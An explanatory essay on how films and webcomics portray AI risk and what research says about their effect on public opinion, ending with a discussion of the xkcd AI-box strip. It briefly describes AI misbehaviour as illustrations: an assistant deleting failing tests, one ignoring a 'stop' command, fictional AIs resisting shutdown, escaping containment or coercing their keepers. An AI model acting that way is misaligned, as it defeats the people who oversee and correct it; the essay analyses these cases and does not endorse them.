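# How comics and popular fiction depict AI risk, and what they do to public opinion

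## What are the risks of AI, and how could a story change what people think of them?

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) are older than the technology, and many people first met the idea of a dangerous thinking machine in one of them. In these films, novels, television series, short stories and comics, computers and robots help, deceive, rule or kill people, and people sometimes mistreat the machines. Researchers in psychology, communication and political science have studied whether such stories change what audiences believe about real AI. Campaigners, officials and companies have often acted as if the stories do. Finding out whether a film changed anyone's mind requires different evidence from describing what it shows.

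### The risks

AI risk means the chance of serious harm from AI. AI safety is the work of preventing that harm, whether from accident, misuse or loss of human control. An engineer who tries to get an unreleased chatbot to explain how to poison someone is doing AI safety work.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. For example, a programmer might tell a coding assistant to make every test pass, and the assistant might delete the tests that fail. Misalignment does not require malice. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other technological threats, says that people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems have no malevolence in them.

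In cases of misuse, the villain is a person, such as a fraudster who clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money. The program works just as the fraudster intends. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. A small example is an assistant told to tidy an inbox that keeps deleting messages after its owner types "stop". Permanent loss of control would be an existential risk, as would human extinction.

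Machine suffering is the possibility that an AI system has experiences that are bad for it. Someone who insults a companion chatbot every evening for fun may be harming it, but only if it feels something, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it does. Machine suffering falls outside AI safety as defined above because the harm is to the machine, but fiction has mixed the two subjects from the start.

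### From Frankenstein to webcomics

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist abandons the living creature he has made, and the creature, lonely and rejected, takes revenge. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers, who rise against their owners and nearly exterminate humanity. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as Hollywood's foundational portrayal of AI. *The Terminator* (1984) added Skynet, a defence system that becomes sentient and tries to wipe out the human race. Brewer and colleagues also list helpful machines, such as Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films, so the common remark that science fiction is hostile to AI is about how often it shows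 harmful machines rather than helpful ones.

Non-technical media here means films, television, novels, short fiction published online, documentaries and comics. A webcomic is a comic that first appears on the web, usually the work of one author without an editor. An explainer comic sets out to teach a subject, while other comics mainly entertain. Comics and films differ in ways that affect their influence. One person can draw a strip in a day or two at almost no cost, and a reader finishes it in a minute. A studio film runs for about two hours, takes hundreds of people and many millions of dollars, and has to satisfy its investors. A comic can therefore include an odd or technical idea that a studio would cut. A film's distributor can put it in front of a mass audience, while a webcomic depends on links and reposts. Most strips reach a small following, and a few travel very far.

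### Framing

A frame is a story line that defines what an issue is about. Entman's *Framing* (1993) describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that favours a certain definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. *The Terminator* has all four. The problem is a war with machines, caused by a defence computer that became conscious. The blame falls on the people who trusted it with the weapons, and the remedy is to destroy it or never to build it. A viewer who later reads about a military AI contract can apply the same frame to it.

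Entman illustrates the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people die, only 22 percent chose it.

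Brewer and colleagues focus on two frames for AI. In the "social progress" frame, AI solves problems and improves lives. In the "Pandora's box" frame, it runs out of control and ends in catastrophe, with Frankenstein's monster as the archetype. If framing works, seeing the first frame should make people more favourable to AI, and seeing the second should make them less so. People who see both should end up in between, or lean towards the one they see more often. Communication researchers call this last possibility the loudness hypothesis.

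A survey experiment can test whether framing changes people's opinions. Researchers randomly give respondents different material, so they can attribute differences in the answers to it. If people answered alike whatever they had read, that would count against framing. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found mixed evidence in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. The two frames produced slightly different answers from each other, but neither produced a clear difference from no frame at all.

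Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because what an audience notices depends on ideas it already holds. That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a researcher can always blame a null result on the audience. Organisations that want to use frames have some reason to test them first. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute's researchers drafted candidate metaphors and values, revised them with an advisory group and then tested them, in a project that included 8,255 people across the United States.

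### Cultivation

George Gerbner developed cultivation theory to explain the effects of watching television for years. Earlier studies looked for changes in attitude after individual messages or genres, while cultivation researchers study television as a whole, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. AURA Lab's *Cultivation Theory* describes their standard test, which compares heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age and education. The theory predicts that someone who watches hours of crime drama every night will give a higher estimate of the share of people involved in violence in a given week than someone who does not.

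Later researchers narrowed the idea of cultivation to single genres, and people usually apply this version to AI. By this account, heavy viewers of science fiction should find AI more dangerous than otherwise similar light viewers do, provided that most of what they watch shows dangerous AI. Brewer and colleagues found scholars who believed that negative portrayals outweigh positive ones, but no systematic analysis, so they left the direction of the effect as an open question. Without a count of the portrayals, researchers could interpret almost any correlation as cultivation.

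Cultivation theory would be in doubt if people who had watched a lot of menacing AI were no more worried than anyone else. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reported something close to this in preliminary findings, in which people who had seen more robot films were more positive about robots. This doesn't clearly refute the theory, because some of the films associated with warmer attitudes, including *Wall-E*, had lovable robots, and people who like robots presumably choose to watch films about them. Following the same people over time, as Brewer and colleagues did, reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it. The theory also gives little reason to expect an effect from one film, let alone one webcomic.

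### Transportation

The third theory is about what happens while someone is reading or watching a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defined transportation as absorption into a story, involving mental imagery, emotion and focused attention, and measured it with a questionnaire.

*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a research review, explains how absorption in a story can change beliefs. Absorbed readers feel with the characters, picture the events vividly and are less inclined to argue with the story. Afterwards, people tend to keep the story's general claims but not its local details. The viewer of a political drama may pick up a view on an issue but won't think the fictional president holds office. By the same logic, a viewer of *The Terminator* won't believe that Skynet exists but might come to believe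 that any sufficiently clever machine will turn on its makers. Labelling a story as fiction seems to offer little protection, since most studies found that the label made no difference to how absorbed people became.

So the more a story about AI absorbs people, the closer their views should move to the story's. A frightening machine should make them more worried about AI, and a pitiable one should make them more sympathetic to it. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis of 76 articles, on many subjects, in which more absorbed people held views closer to the story's. But they also report that people get absorbed more easily in stories that fit what they already believe, which could partly explain the correlation.

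A better test is to distract readers from the story. Researchers have done this by telling them to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil, or to count how often a number appeared at the bottom of the screen. These tasks lower transportation, while attempts to raise it above its normal level have failed. If distracted readers of a story about AI changed their minds as much as undistracted readers, transportation would not be the cause.

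Stories would also have no special advantage if a plain list of facts worked just as well. The general evidence comparing the two, much of it from health campaigns, is mixed. One meta-analysis in the review found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

Comics don't seem to be at a disadvantage under this theory. Readers of a scene from John Grisham's novel *The Rainmaker* were as absorbed as people who watched the same scene on film. In another study, adding pictures to a written story about mental illness made readers more engaged and led them to argue against it less. These findings may not apply to an explainer comic with no characters or chain of events, because it may hardly be a story.

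### Synthetic experience

Transportation might explain a shift in attitude after a film ends. In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), an article in a journal of international relations, J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave go further, proposing that people build a mental construction out of fictional material and later draw on it much as they draw on memories or on things they learned from a textbook. They call this construction a synthetic experience and think it can even displace accurate information, contrary to the ordinary assumption that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts.

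Their main case is Tom Clancy, the American writer of military thrillers. In passages reproduced in *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), they say that Ronald Reagan prepared for his Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev by reading *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a non-nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Reagan later recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. One writer they cite says the book gave Reagan some of his confidence to propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

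On this theory, an official who has never dealt with an AI system that resists being switched off might treat HAL or Skynet as a precedent. Details that exist only in films should then appear in people's judgements about real systems, even when better information is available. If accurate information reliably displaced those details, the theory would be wrong. *Memory of Fictional Information* (2023) proposes a middle position, in which people mostly keep fact and fiction separate in memory but fiction still affects their attitudes and beliefs.

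It is difficult to show that a particular story changed someone's opinion. In *Popular Culture Matters* (2019), a symposium by Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, the foreign-policy scholar Valerie Hudson objected that people carry many contradictory stories, and that researchers cannot tell which one influenced them by collecting public admissions of influence. She also doubted that there are still many stories that everyone can be assumed to know. Daniel and Musgrave answered that their mechanism is falsifiable, and suggested testing familiar but fictional plot devices against accurate but unfamiliar non-fiction. That seems a fair reply about what could be tested, but the Clancy case remains an anecdote about an unusually powerful reader.

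### Vocabulary, concern and policy

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that fiction supplies the words and pictures people use for AI, that it changes how worried they are, and that it changes which policies they support. Javorsky recalls that when her institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it." That is good evidence for the first claim, at least for the people who choose pictures for articles. The Scientific American article that quotes her also claims that entertainment strongly shapes perceptions of AI, which would need evidence from audiences. A Hungarian literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, is more careful. It treats science fiction as a cultural reference point for thinking about AI, but finds that its effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily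 on context.

The dispute over autonomous weapons shows that a term can be common in a debate without being the reason people take sides. Campaigners for a treaty ban call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering with images from films. Writing in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young point out that both sides assume the phrase works. Their survey experiment varied the phrase and whether questions about films came first. The second variation tested priming, which means bringing an idea to mind just before a question so that it may affect the answer. The phrase on its own did not raise opposition to the weapons.

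Worry about AI also doesn't determine which policies a person supports. Someone who fears AI might want the government to ban it, to pay for research into making it safe, or to make sure their own country's army gets it first. The support index that Bingaman and colleagues used averages answers on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. A badly frightened person who wants the government to fund safety research could therefore score about the same as someone who has never thought about AI.

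## Who causes the harm in fiction about AI: the machine, its makers or its users?

Many people who write about AI assume that films show it as a menace, but Brewer and colleagues found no count to support this. In *Position*, their paper against inflated claims by AI researchers, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) describe media portrayals as leaning towards robots that threaten mankind.

Andrew Maynard, who writes about emerging technology, also looked for a count and found none, so he made his own in May 2026 and described it in Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*. His corpus has 169 films from 31 countries, dated 1927 to 2026, all with AI at the centre of the plot. He sorted them by the kind of future they show. He classed 32 percent as dystopias, in which AI helps to make life substantially worse. Another 22 percent show the present continuing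 with AI added, and 12 percent show gradual improvement. The share of dystopias has fallen over the decades. American films were the least likely to be dystopian among the five countries and regions he compared, which surprised him.

Maynard's title depends on how he drew his categories. He uses "dystopia" only for films in which humans are still the ones living in the bad future. He puts films in which machines defeat, imprison or exterminate humanity in a separate category, supersession. *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods, seems to belong there, although most viewers would call it a dystopia. So the share of films in which AI leads to something terrible must be higher than 32 percent.

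Maynard classified the films using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant made by Anthropic, and he directed the work and assessed it at every step. He calls Claude his "not-always-reliable research assistant" and warns that the categories are subjective and that the study is not yet of publication quality. He has put the data online, so other people could check his results by classifying the same films without seeing his answers and measuring how often they agree with him. His percentages give an obscure film the same weight as a blockbuster, so they describe what filmmakers have made but are a poor measure of what audiences have seen.

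Maynard's definition of dystopia covers both films in which AI causes the misery and films in which someone uses AI to cause it, so the corpus can't settle who causes the harm, either. A film about a dictator who uses a surveillance computer could get the same label as one about a computer that seizes power. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) classified 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers, but they chose the systems partly for their diversity, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common each type is in fiction.

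Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four recurring hopes about such machines, each with a related fear. People hope to live for ever, but fear that they will stop being human in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that they will then lose interest in one another. They hope to use machines to dominate their enemies, but fear that the machines will rise against them.

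Three of the four fears can come true while the machine does exactly what its owners asked, and only an uprising requires it to turn on people. WTOP's *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to films about AI, describes the humans in *WALL-E* (2008) as lazy, stuck to their screens and leaving all their thinking to computers. The passengers are helpless long before the ship's autopilot turns out to be an antagonist.

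### The lone inventor

Films often leave out the AI's maker. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained of stories with an evil AI and "invisible programmers". The largest study of who builds the machines on screen, *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023), supports their complaint. It started from 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes and found 142 with an AI, released between 1920 and 2020. In 56 of those 142, the audience never clearly learns who made the AI.

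The remaining 86 films have 116 makers, an average of about 1.3 per film. This is the lone-inventor convention, in which one brilliant person builds a thinking machine more or less unaided. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, traces the mad scientist who works alone in an isolated laboratory back to medieval stories about alchemists. TechRadar's *8 movies about our current relationship with AI* describes Mary Shelley's Frankenstein as working in isolation, racing ahead of his peers and then refusing responsibility for what he has made, a description that would fit many of his successors. According to *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, the inventor Rotwang in *Metropolis* (1927) tries to sow chaos by building a robot double of a young woman whom the workers trust. By *Iron Man* (2008) and its sequels, the inventor had become a hero but was just as solitary, and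 Cave and colleagues point out that Tony Stark solves the problem of time travel in one night.

The novelist L. R. Lam says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that writers often show one inventor when real science is far more collaborative, and that this gives people the wrong idea about power. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says in the same article that she doesn't think science fiction is to blame for how people treat chatbots.

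Lam's objection matters most for the endings of these stories. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the heroes try to save three billion lives. They persuade the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet to help them blow up his laboratory. In reality, thousands of people work on the leading AI systems, many of the methods are public, and several companies build similar systems at the same time, so if one engineer quit, others would soon take over his projects.

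Cave and colleagues were mainly interested in gender. Of the 116 makers, 107 were male and 9, or 8 percent, were female. The researchers compare this with the real AI workforce, which is 22 percent women. The comparison is a little loose, because the 116 include robots, aliens and corporations, and because the films span a century while the workforce figure is recent. But the share is similar among the human characters alone, at 7 women out of 95, or 7 percent. The first woman to create an AI in any of the films was Frau Farbissina, the villain's assistant in *Austin Powers: International Man of Mystery* (1997). The filmmakers presented 38 of the makers as geniuses, 37 of them male. About half of the nine female makers were subordinate to a man or, in *Transcendence* (2014), married to a more famous one.

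In about a fifth of the films in the same data, a male creator makes a humanlike AI to satisfy a private wish. Nine of these men want to replace someone they have lost, five want an ideal lover, and six want a copy of themselves. Neither money nor competition is their main motive. But inventors often work for a corporation. The AI is a corporate product in 32 of the 86 films, and in 10 of those no scientist seems to be in charge of it. Men run all the corporations except the one in *The Emoji Movie*, which is run by a female emoji.

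### Ex Machina

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) has an inventor and a corporation, although the corporation stays off screen. Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its chief executive, Nathan. Nathan has built a humanlike robot, Ava, and wants Caleb to judge whether she has a mind. Ava convinces Caleb that she needs rescuing. He helps her escape, and she kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

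Viewers disagree about who is at fault in *Ex Machina*. Blaze Media's *6 movies that warned us about AI* blames the robot, Ava, who uses unsuspecting humans "for her own selfish purposes". In NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026), the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel groups her with HAL as machines that have unintended consequences despite their creators' best intentions. Cave and colleagues blame her maker, Nathan, who takes the data for his robots illegally, forces earlier models to serve him sexually, and is so rich and isolated that nobody can stop him. Some scholars covered in the research review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* go further and see Ava as a feminist robot who wins her independence.

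Nathan's behaviour is hard to reconcile with "best intentions". Late in the film he tells Caleb that the interviews were a pretext, and that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. He was looking for the behaviour that got him killed. An engineer would call this a containment failure, because Nathan expected Ava to try to get out and didn't secure the building well enough to stop her. The Blaze Media reading instead treats Ava's wish to leave a locked room as a defect in her, although most prisoners also want to leave.

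In *Ex Machina*, Garland makes Nathan vain, cruel and lonely. When Caleb asks why he made Ava, Nathan's excuse is that this kind of AI was bound to arrive sooner or later. If that is true, other companies must be close behind him, and the danger doesn't end with his death. But the film shows no other companies, and no colleagues, directors or inspectors. Leaving them out makes for a tense film with a handful of characters in one house, but it also means that viewers see nothing wrong with AI development except Nathan.

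### From mad scientists to founders

Nathan is halfway between Frankenstein and a newer kind of villain. Fakti's *How tech billionaires have become Hollywoods new villains* traces the source of danger in science fiction from mad scientists to faceless companies such as Cyberdyne Systems, which builds Skynet, and now often to one recognisable entrepreneur. newmoney's *Χόλιγουντ*, a Greek summary of a Business Insider essay, describes how Cyberdyne changed over the Terminator series. In 1984 it was a heavy-industry firm in the Los Angeles area. By *Terminator Genisys* (2015) it had moved to a glittering campus that resembled the headquarters of the software company Oracle, and two of the producers were children of Oracle's chief executive. According to the essay, mad scientists were a threat because they broke the laws of nature, and the Silicon Valley villain is worse because he does it for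 profit.

The historian Joe Street dates the change more narrowly. In Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026), he says that films about technology executives were youthful and quirky in the 2010s and have since turned dark. This fits the best-known examples, but nobody has measured it. Professor Ted Underwood says in the newmoney piece that the history of such villains would be hard to code, because a researcher would also have to count how often the same types appear as heroes, such as the weapons billionaire Tony Stark.

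*Mountainhead* (2025), a television film by Jesse Armstrong, is about four rich friends who spend a weekend in a mountain house. One owns a social network and has just released AI tools that let anybody make convincing fake videos, which set off massacres and riots around the world. Another owns software that can tell real footage from fake, but he won't simply hand it over, and the other three decide to murder him. Armstrong blames the men who release and profit from the tools. Their motives are money, status and, for the oldest, who is dying, the hope that AI will let him upload his mind and live for ever. That hope, which Cave and Dihal call immortality, becomes a reason not to slow down.

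Strictly speaking, the massacres in *Mountainhead* result from misuse, because strangers make the videos and the tools do what these users want. But the strangers and their victims appear only in clips on the friends' phones. A viewer learns almost nothing about why anyone would make such a video or how a government might respond. The film keeps its audience with the friends because the satire depends on their isolation from the results of their work.

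### Artificial

The men in *Mountainhead* have invented names, but by late 2026 filmmakers were using the names of real people. In *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs*, the journalist Sharon Waxman counts six films, documentaries and series within a few months that criticize Silicon Valley, including Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, with Jeremy Strong as Mark Zuckerberg. The one about AI is Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, a satirical drama about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

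The script, by the comedy writer Simon Rich, begins in 2003. According to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*, the young mathematician Ilya Sutskever arrives at the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's office convinced that machines as capable as people are possible in his lifetime. He needs money to build larger systems and gets it by joining Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They set up OpenAI as a non-profit, which is supposed to keep it honest. Musk leaves because progress is too slow. The film then covers the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and his return within days.

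Guadagnino and Rich put most of the blame on Altman, played by Andrew Garfield. The Indian Express' *Artificial trailer* (2026) describes a trailer in which Altman says he doesn't mind lying if it serves a greater purpose. When his colleagues tell him that the company is moving too fast, he replies that Musk would get there faster. When they discover that ChatGPT can lie, he denies it and slams the laptop shut. The scene focuses on Altman's character rather than on why the program said something false.

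The filmmakers treat Sutskever, the film's moral centre, more gently, but they still fault him. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* describes a man so sure that AI will end hunger and disease that he rejects a slower timetable, and who realises only later that the people around him care more about being first than about being ethical. Los Angeles Times' *Yura Borisov on 'Artificial,' what AI can't do and life after 'Anora'* (2026) puts the cause beyond any one character, describing the film as a study of how Silicon Valley capitalism warped a technology meant for education. The same article reports that Borisov, who plays Sutskever, chose not to meet him, and that Guadagnino advised the cast to stay away from the real people. Only Mark Rylance met the man he was playing, Hinton. The characters are therefore mostly interpretations of public material, and the film's Altman is not evidence about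 the real one. Altman said of the trailer that "it looks like an awful movie" (Sottile, 2026, *Hollywood turns on big tech*).

Critics disagree about how the focus on personalities affects the subject. TheWrap's reviewer thinks it ties an abstract fear of doomsday to something tangible. Mother Jones's *Artificial goes after our Silicon Valley overlords* (2026) complains that the characters are caricatures and that the film addresses existential risk only through lines such as Altman's "Countries will fall." According to that review, the only specific harm in the film is AI's contribution to one person's suicide. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Sampson (2026), in *Aaron Sorkin’s ‘The Social Reckoning’ Is Obsessed With Mark Zuckerberg*, similarly objects that the monstrous Zuckerberg in Sorkin's film at times hides what is hideous about the business model.

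We can test Sampson's objection on *Artificial* by imagining the same plot with a kind and honest man in Altman's job. He would still need billions of dollars for computers, his investors would still want a return, and Musk and Google would still be racing against him. He might resist these pressures for longer. The script contains all of them, and reviewers noticed them, but most of the scenes they describe are about who lied to whom, so viewers could easily leave such a film thinking that OpenAI needed a better chief executive.

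### Could these films backfire on Hollywood?

Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, a report for TIME, warns that the new films about tech villains could harm the industry's AI ambitions or "backfire spectacularly against Hollywood itself". They could hurt Hollywood because technology companies own or finance a good deal of it.

Amazon's business with OpenAI may be why *Artificial*, a film about Sam Altman, nearly went unreleased. *Amazon's Boss Explains Why the Sam Altman Movie Got Axed* (Strange, 2026) gives the dates. Rich pitched the film to Amazon MGM Studios in 2024, and Guadagnino joined around June 2025. About five months later, OpenAI and Amazon agreed a $38 billion cloud computing deal. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In June, when the film was almost finished, Amazon announced that it would not release it. The distributor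 Neon picked up the film within weeks, and it premiered at the New York Film Festival in October, before its American release on 25 December.

Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, states as fact that executives shelved the film because of Amazon's business with OpenAI. The order of events makes this plausible, but Amazon has not confirmed it. Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, wrote at the time that Amazon had given no reason and that Hollywood was bound to be suspicious. Faber (2026), in *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*, quotes the company as saying only that the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio". Studios sometimes drop films because they expect a loss, and this one had cost $40 million. Bogen also reports that Netflix, A24 and Focus Features avoided the film, possibly because they feared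 OpenAI or doubted it would sell.

A screenwriter with an idea about an AI company now knows that the buyer may be an investor in that company. Waxman lists Netflix, Amazon and Apple as major players, and notes that a funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion when Disney was worth $187 billion. She also suggests that the filmmakers are motivated by vengeance and jealousy, which lets the companies dismiss any film about them as a grudge. Still, owners with ties to technology don't always block such stories. CBS, which belongs to the family that made its fortune from Oracle, broadcasts *Cupertino*, a drama about two lawyers who represent people harmed by the technology elite.

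### When people misuse the machine

Writers need a different plot when a machine acts on its own than when a user causes the harm. In the first case, the characters usually discover that something they relied on is working against them. They try to switch it off and it resists, and much of the suspense comes from whether they will succeed. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL won't let an astronaut back into the ship because, he says, the mission is too important for the crew to jeopardise.

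In stories about misuse, the machine obeys a villain, who also controls the off switch. The audience wants to know who the villain is, what he wants and whether anyone will catch him, so the story becomes a crime story or a political thriller. Stopping the machine doesn't solve the problem if he can buy another one. *Slaughterbots*, a short film by campaigners about killer drones, and an *xkcd* strip about the people who control the robots both follow this pattern.

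A writer could quite often replace the AI in such a story with a stolen virus or a nuclear warhead and hardly change a scene. But AI makes some crimes different by making them easy to repeat on a large scale. A fraudster who clones a young man's voice can phone ten thousand grandmothers in a night. A film about him would probably follow one grandmother, because an audience can care about her, but the crime would then look like an ordinary fraud. *Mountainhead* conveys the scale better. Armstrong's four friends watch the forged videos multiply faster than anyone could answer them, and the harm doesn't depend on any single forger.

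In some plots the machine does the harm, but the writers make clear that people gave it the means. In the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025, a rogue AI called the Entity is loose on the world's networks, and governments would rather capture and use it than destroy it. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant tries to take over the world. Its maker's chief executive then admits, in a line WTOP quotes, that it may have been a bad idea to give people's data to a superintelligent AI "as part of an unregulated tech monopoly".

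### Risks that rarely reach the screen

Existing counts sort films by other features, so claims about which risks filmmakers neglect have to rest on examples. Competition between companies seems hard to film. Suppose two companies each want to test a new AI system for six months before selling it. Each knows that if it waits and the other doesn't, it will lose its customers and perhaps its investors, so both release after one month. Everyone may be decent and worried, and each company would have waited if the other had promised to. The story has no villain for the hero to confront and no scene in which anyone makes an obviously wicked choice.

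When films do show competition, they tend to turn it into a quarrel. Altman's reply about Musk in the *Artificial* trailer sums up the problem fairly in one line, but it sounds like vanity because it involves two famous rivals. *Between the Sleep and the Dream of Reason*, an essay on dystopian cinema, finds that makers of films about poverty, war and ecological ruin similarly often avoid thinking about systemic causes and blame a vague, violent "human nature" instead.

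Gradual loss of control is hard to show in the length of a film. A hospital might let a program suggest the order in which doctors see patients, then let it decide the order, and later dismiss the staff who knew how to do the job by hand. The hospital would not lose control on any particular day, but after ten years it could not go back. In *Terminator 2*, by contrast, Skynet becomes self-aware at an exact time, 2:14 a.m. Eastern Time on 29 August. *WALL-E* comes closer than most films to showing a gradual loss of control, but it starts centuries after people gave up running things, so the audience sees only the result.

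Scriptwriters also avoid stories in which an AI causes harm by mistake, perhaps because an antagonist needs to want something. No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* advises writers that films need characters and that it is hard to make one out of an AI. It cites The Hollywood Reporter's view that evil AI has become boring, based on the failure of *M3GAN 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and the latest *Mission: Impossible*. Three films are weak evidence, and Blaze Media thinks *M3GAN 2.0* failed because it betrayed the themes of the original. But writers usually turn a program into a character by giving it ambition or spite, and a program that simply does the wrong thing has neither. Horror can use this lack of motive. Calacci, interviewed by the NZ Herald about AI and horror films, says people find the tools eerie because things happen without a cause they can see.

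The thriller *WarGames* (1983) also has no villain. A teenager breaks into a military computer because he thinks he has found some unreleased games, and he starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer can't tell the game from reality and prepares to launch the missiles. As KQED puts it, nobody had told the defence network that they were only playing. The boy means no harm, and the computer has no intentions. Earlier in the film, officials take the men out of the missile silos because some of them failed to fire during a drill. A general objects, but the officials think the change is a sensible precaution. The suspense still comes from a countdown that a clever boy has to stop.

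Television may have more room for this kind of story. In one episode of *Cupertino*, which Fakti summarises, a drone accidentally kills someone and its manufacturer tries to blame a programmer. In another, a mysterious informant insists that a company resembling Anthropic put more restrictions on its most powerful model. A legal drama doesn't need a machine with a personality, because the plot can come from lawyers arguing about who was responsible.

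## What do webcomics say about the dangers of AI?

Two webcomics have repeatedly featured AI over the years, and some of their jokes draw on ideas that circulate mainly among people who work on AI safety. Randall Munroe draws *xkcd*, a stick-figure comic about science and computing, and adds a line of "title text" that appears when a reader hovers the cursor over the picture. Zach Weinersmith, called Zach Weiner in older discussions, draws *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC), which has an extra panel behind a red button.

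Both men draw to entertain, and comics made to teach work differently. But each of these jokes depends on a claim about AI that the reader has to accept long enough to laugh. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how funny the joke is.

### An AI that likes its box

xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) begins with two stick figures beside a laptop, which a cable connects to a box. The label warns people not to open it because it contains a superintelligent AI, meaning one much smarter than any human. One of the figures, whom fans call Cueball, explains that such an AI could convince anyone of anything, so nobody could contain it once it was able to talk. His companion Black Hat, who misbehaves for fun throughout the series, opens the box. According to the transcript in explain xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment*, a page on a wiki written by fans, a small glowing star floats out, says that it liked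 the box and asks Black Hat to put it back. He refuses. The star then fills the panel with harsh light and repeats its demand in huge capitals, and he gives in.

Munroe is mocking a real argument. Some people who theorised about superintelligent AI suggested keeping it on an isolated computer, where it could talk to its makers but not reach the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and started the online forum LessWrong, replied that even talking to it would be dangerous. To support this, he played the AI in conversations with people who thought isolation would work and had bet money that they wouldn't let him out. Some of them let him out, but he has refused to explain how he persuaded them. He says that if he released the transcripts, readers might conclude that his arguments would never have worked on them.

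These games show that one person can talk some volunteers into opening an imaginary box, which counts against anyone who claims that nothing could persuade them. They are weaker evidence about real containment. In *Image*, a LessWrong thread from about January 2011, a commenter objected that engineers who test a dangerous program don't rely on one human guard and could restore the program to its factory settings between tests. Another commenter answered that the AI would still have to interact with the outside world enough for people to judge whether it was safe, and that doing this without danger seemed hard.

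The joke in the strip depends on readers assuming that any AI would want to get out of the box, but Munroe's AI wants to stay in. That wish is less absurd than it seems. As explain xkcd points out, some researchers have proposed building an AI that only answers questions and wants to stay where it is, because that goal may be easier to specify than doing good in the world. But wanting to stay in doesn't make the AI in the strip safe. It gets its way by frightening the man who holds the box, and it would have got out the same way if it had wanted to, so Cueball is right to fear its power even though he misjudges what it wants.

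Readers of the wiki argued over whether the star persuades Black Hat or threatens him. One suggested that Munroe used special effects because he had no way to write a superintelligent argument. Every author who puts a superhuman mind in a story has this problem, since authors can't write speeches cleverer than they are. The most believable moment may come earlier, when Black Hat lifts the lid without any persuasion because he is bored and the box isn't locked.

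The title text is about Roko's basilisk, the idea that a powerful future AI might torture people who had realised it could exist and hadn't helped to build it. A user called Roko posted the idea on the LessWrong forum. It horrified some readers, because knowing about it would make someone a target, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. Munroe says he is working on an AI that will torment everyone who failed to make fun of the people involved. The joke is also a decent argument. If an AI that punishes the opposite group is just as easy to imagine, the original threat gives nobody a reason to obey it.

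Munroe returned to the idea of an AI confined in a box in the title text of xkcd's *Isolation*. He writes that by 2060 the AI that talks its way out is becoming a relic, because newer AIs are too busy with their internal simulations to notice that they are in boxes.

### Who gives the orders?

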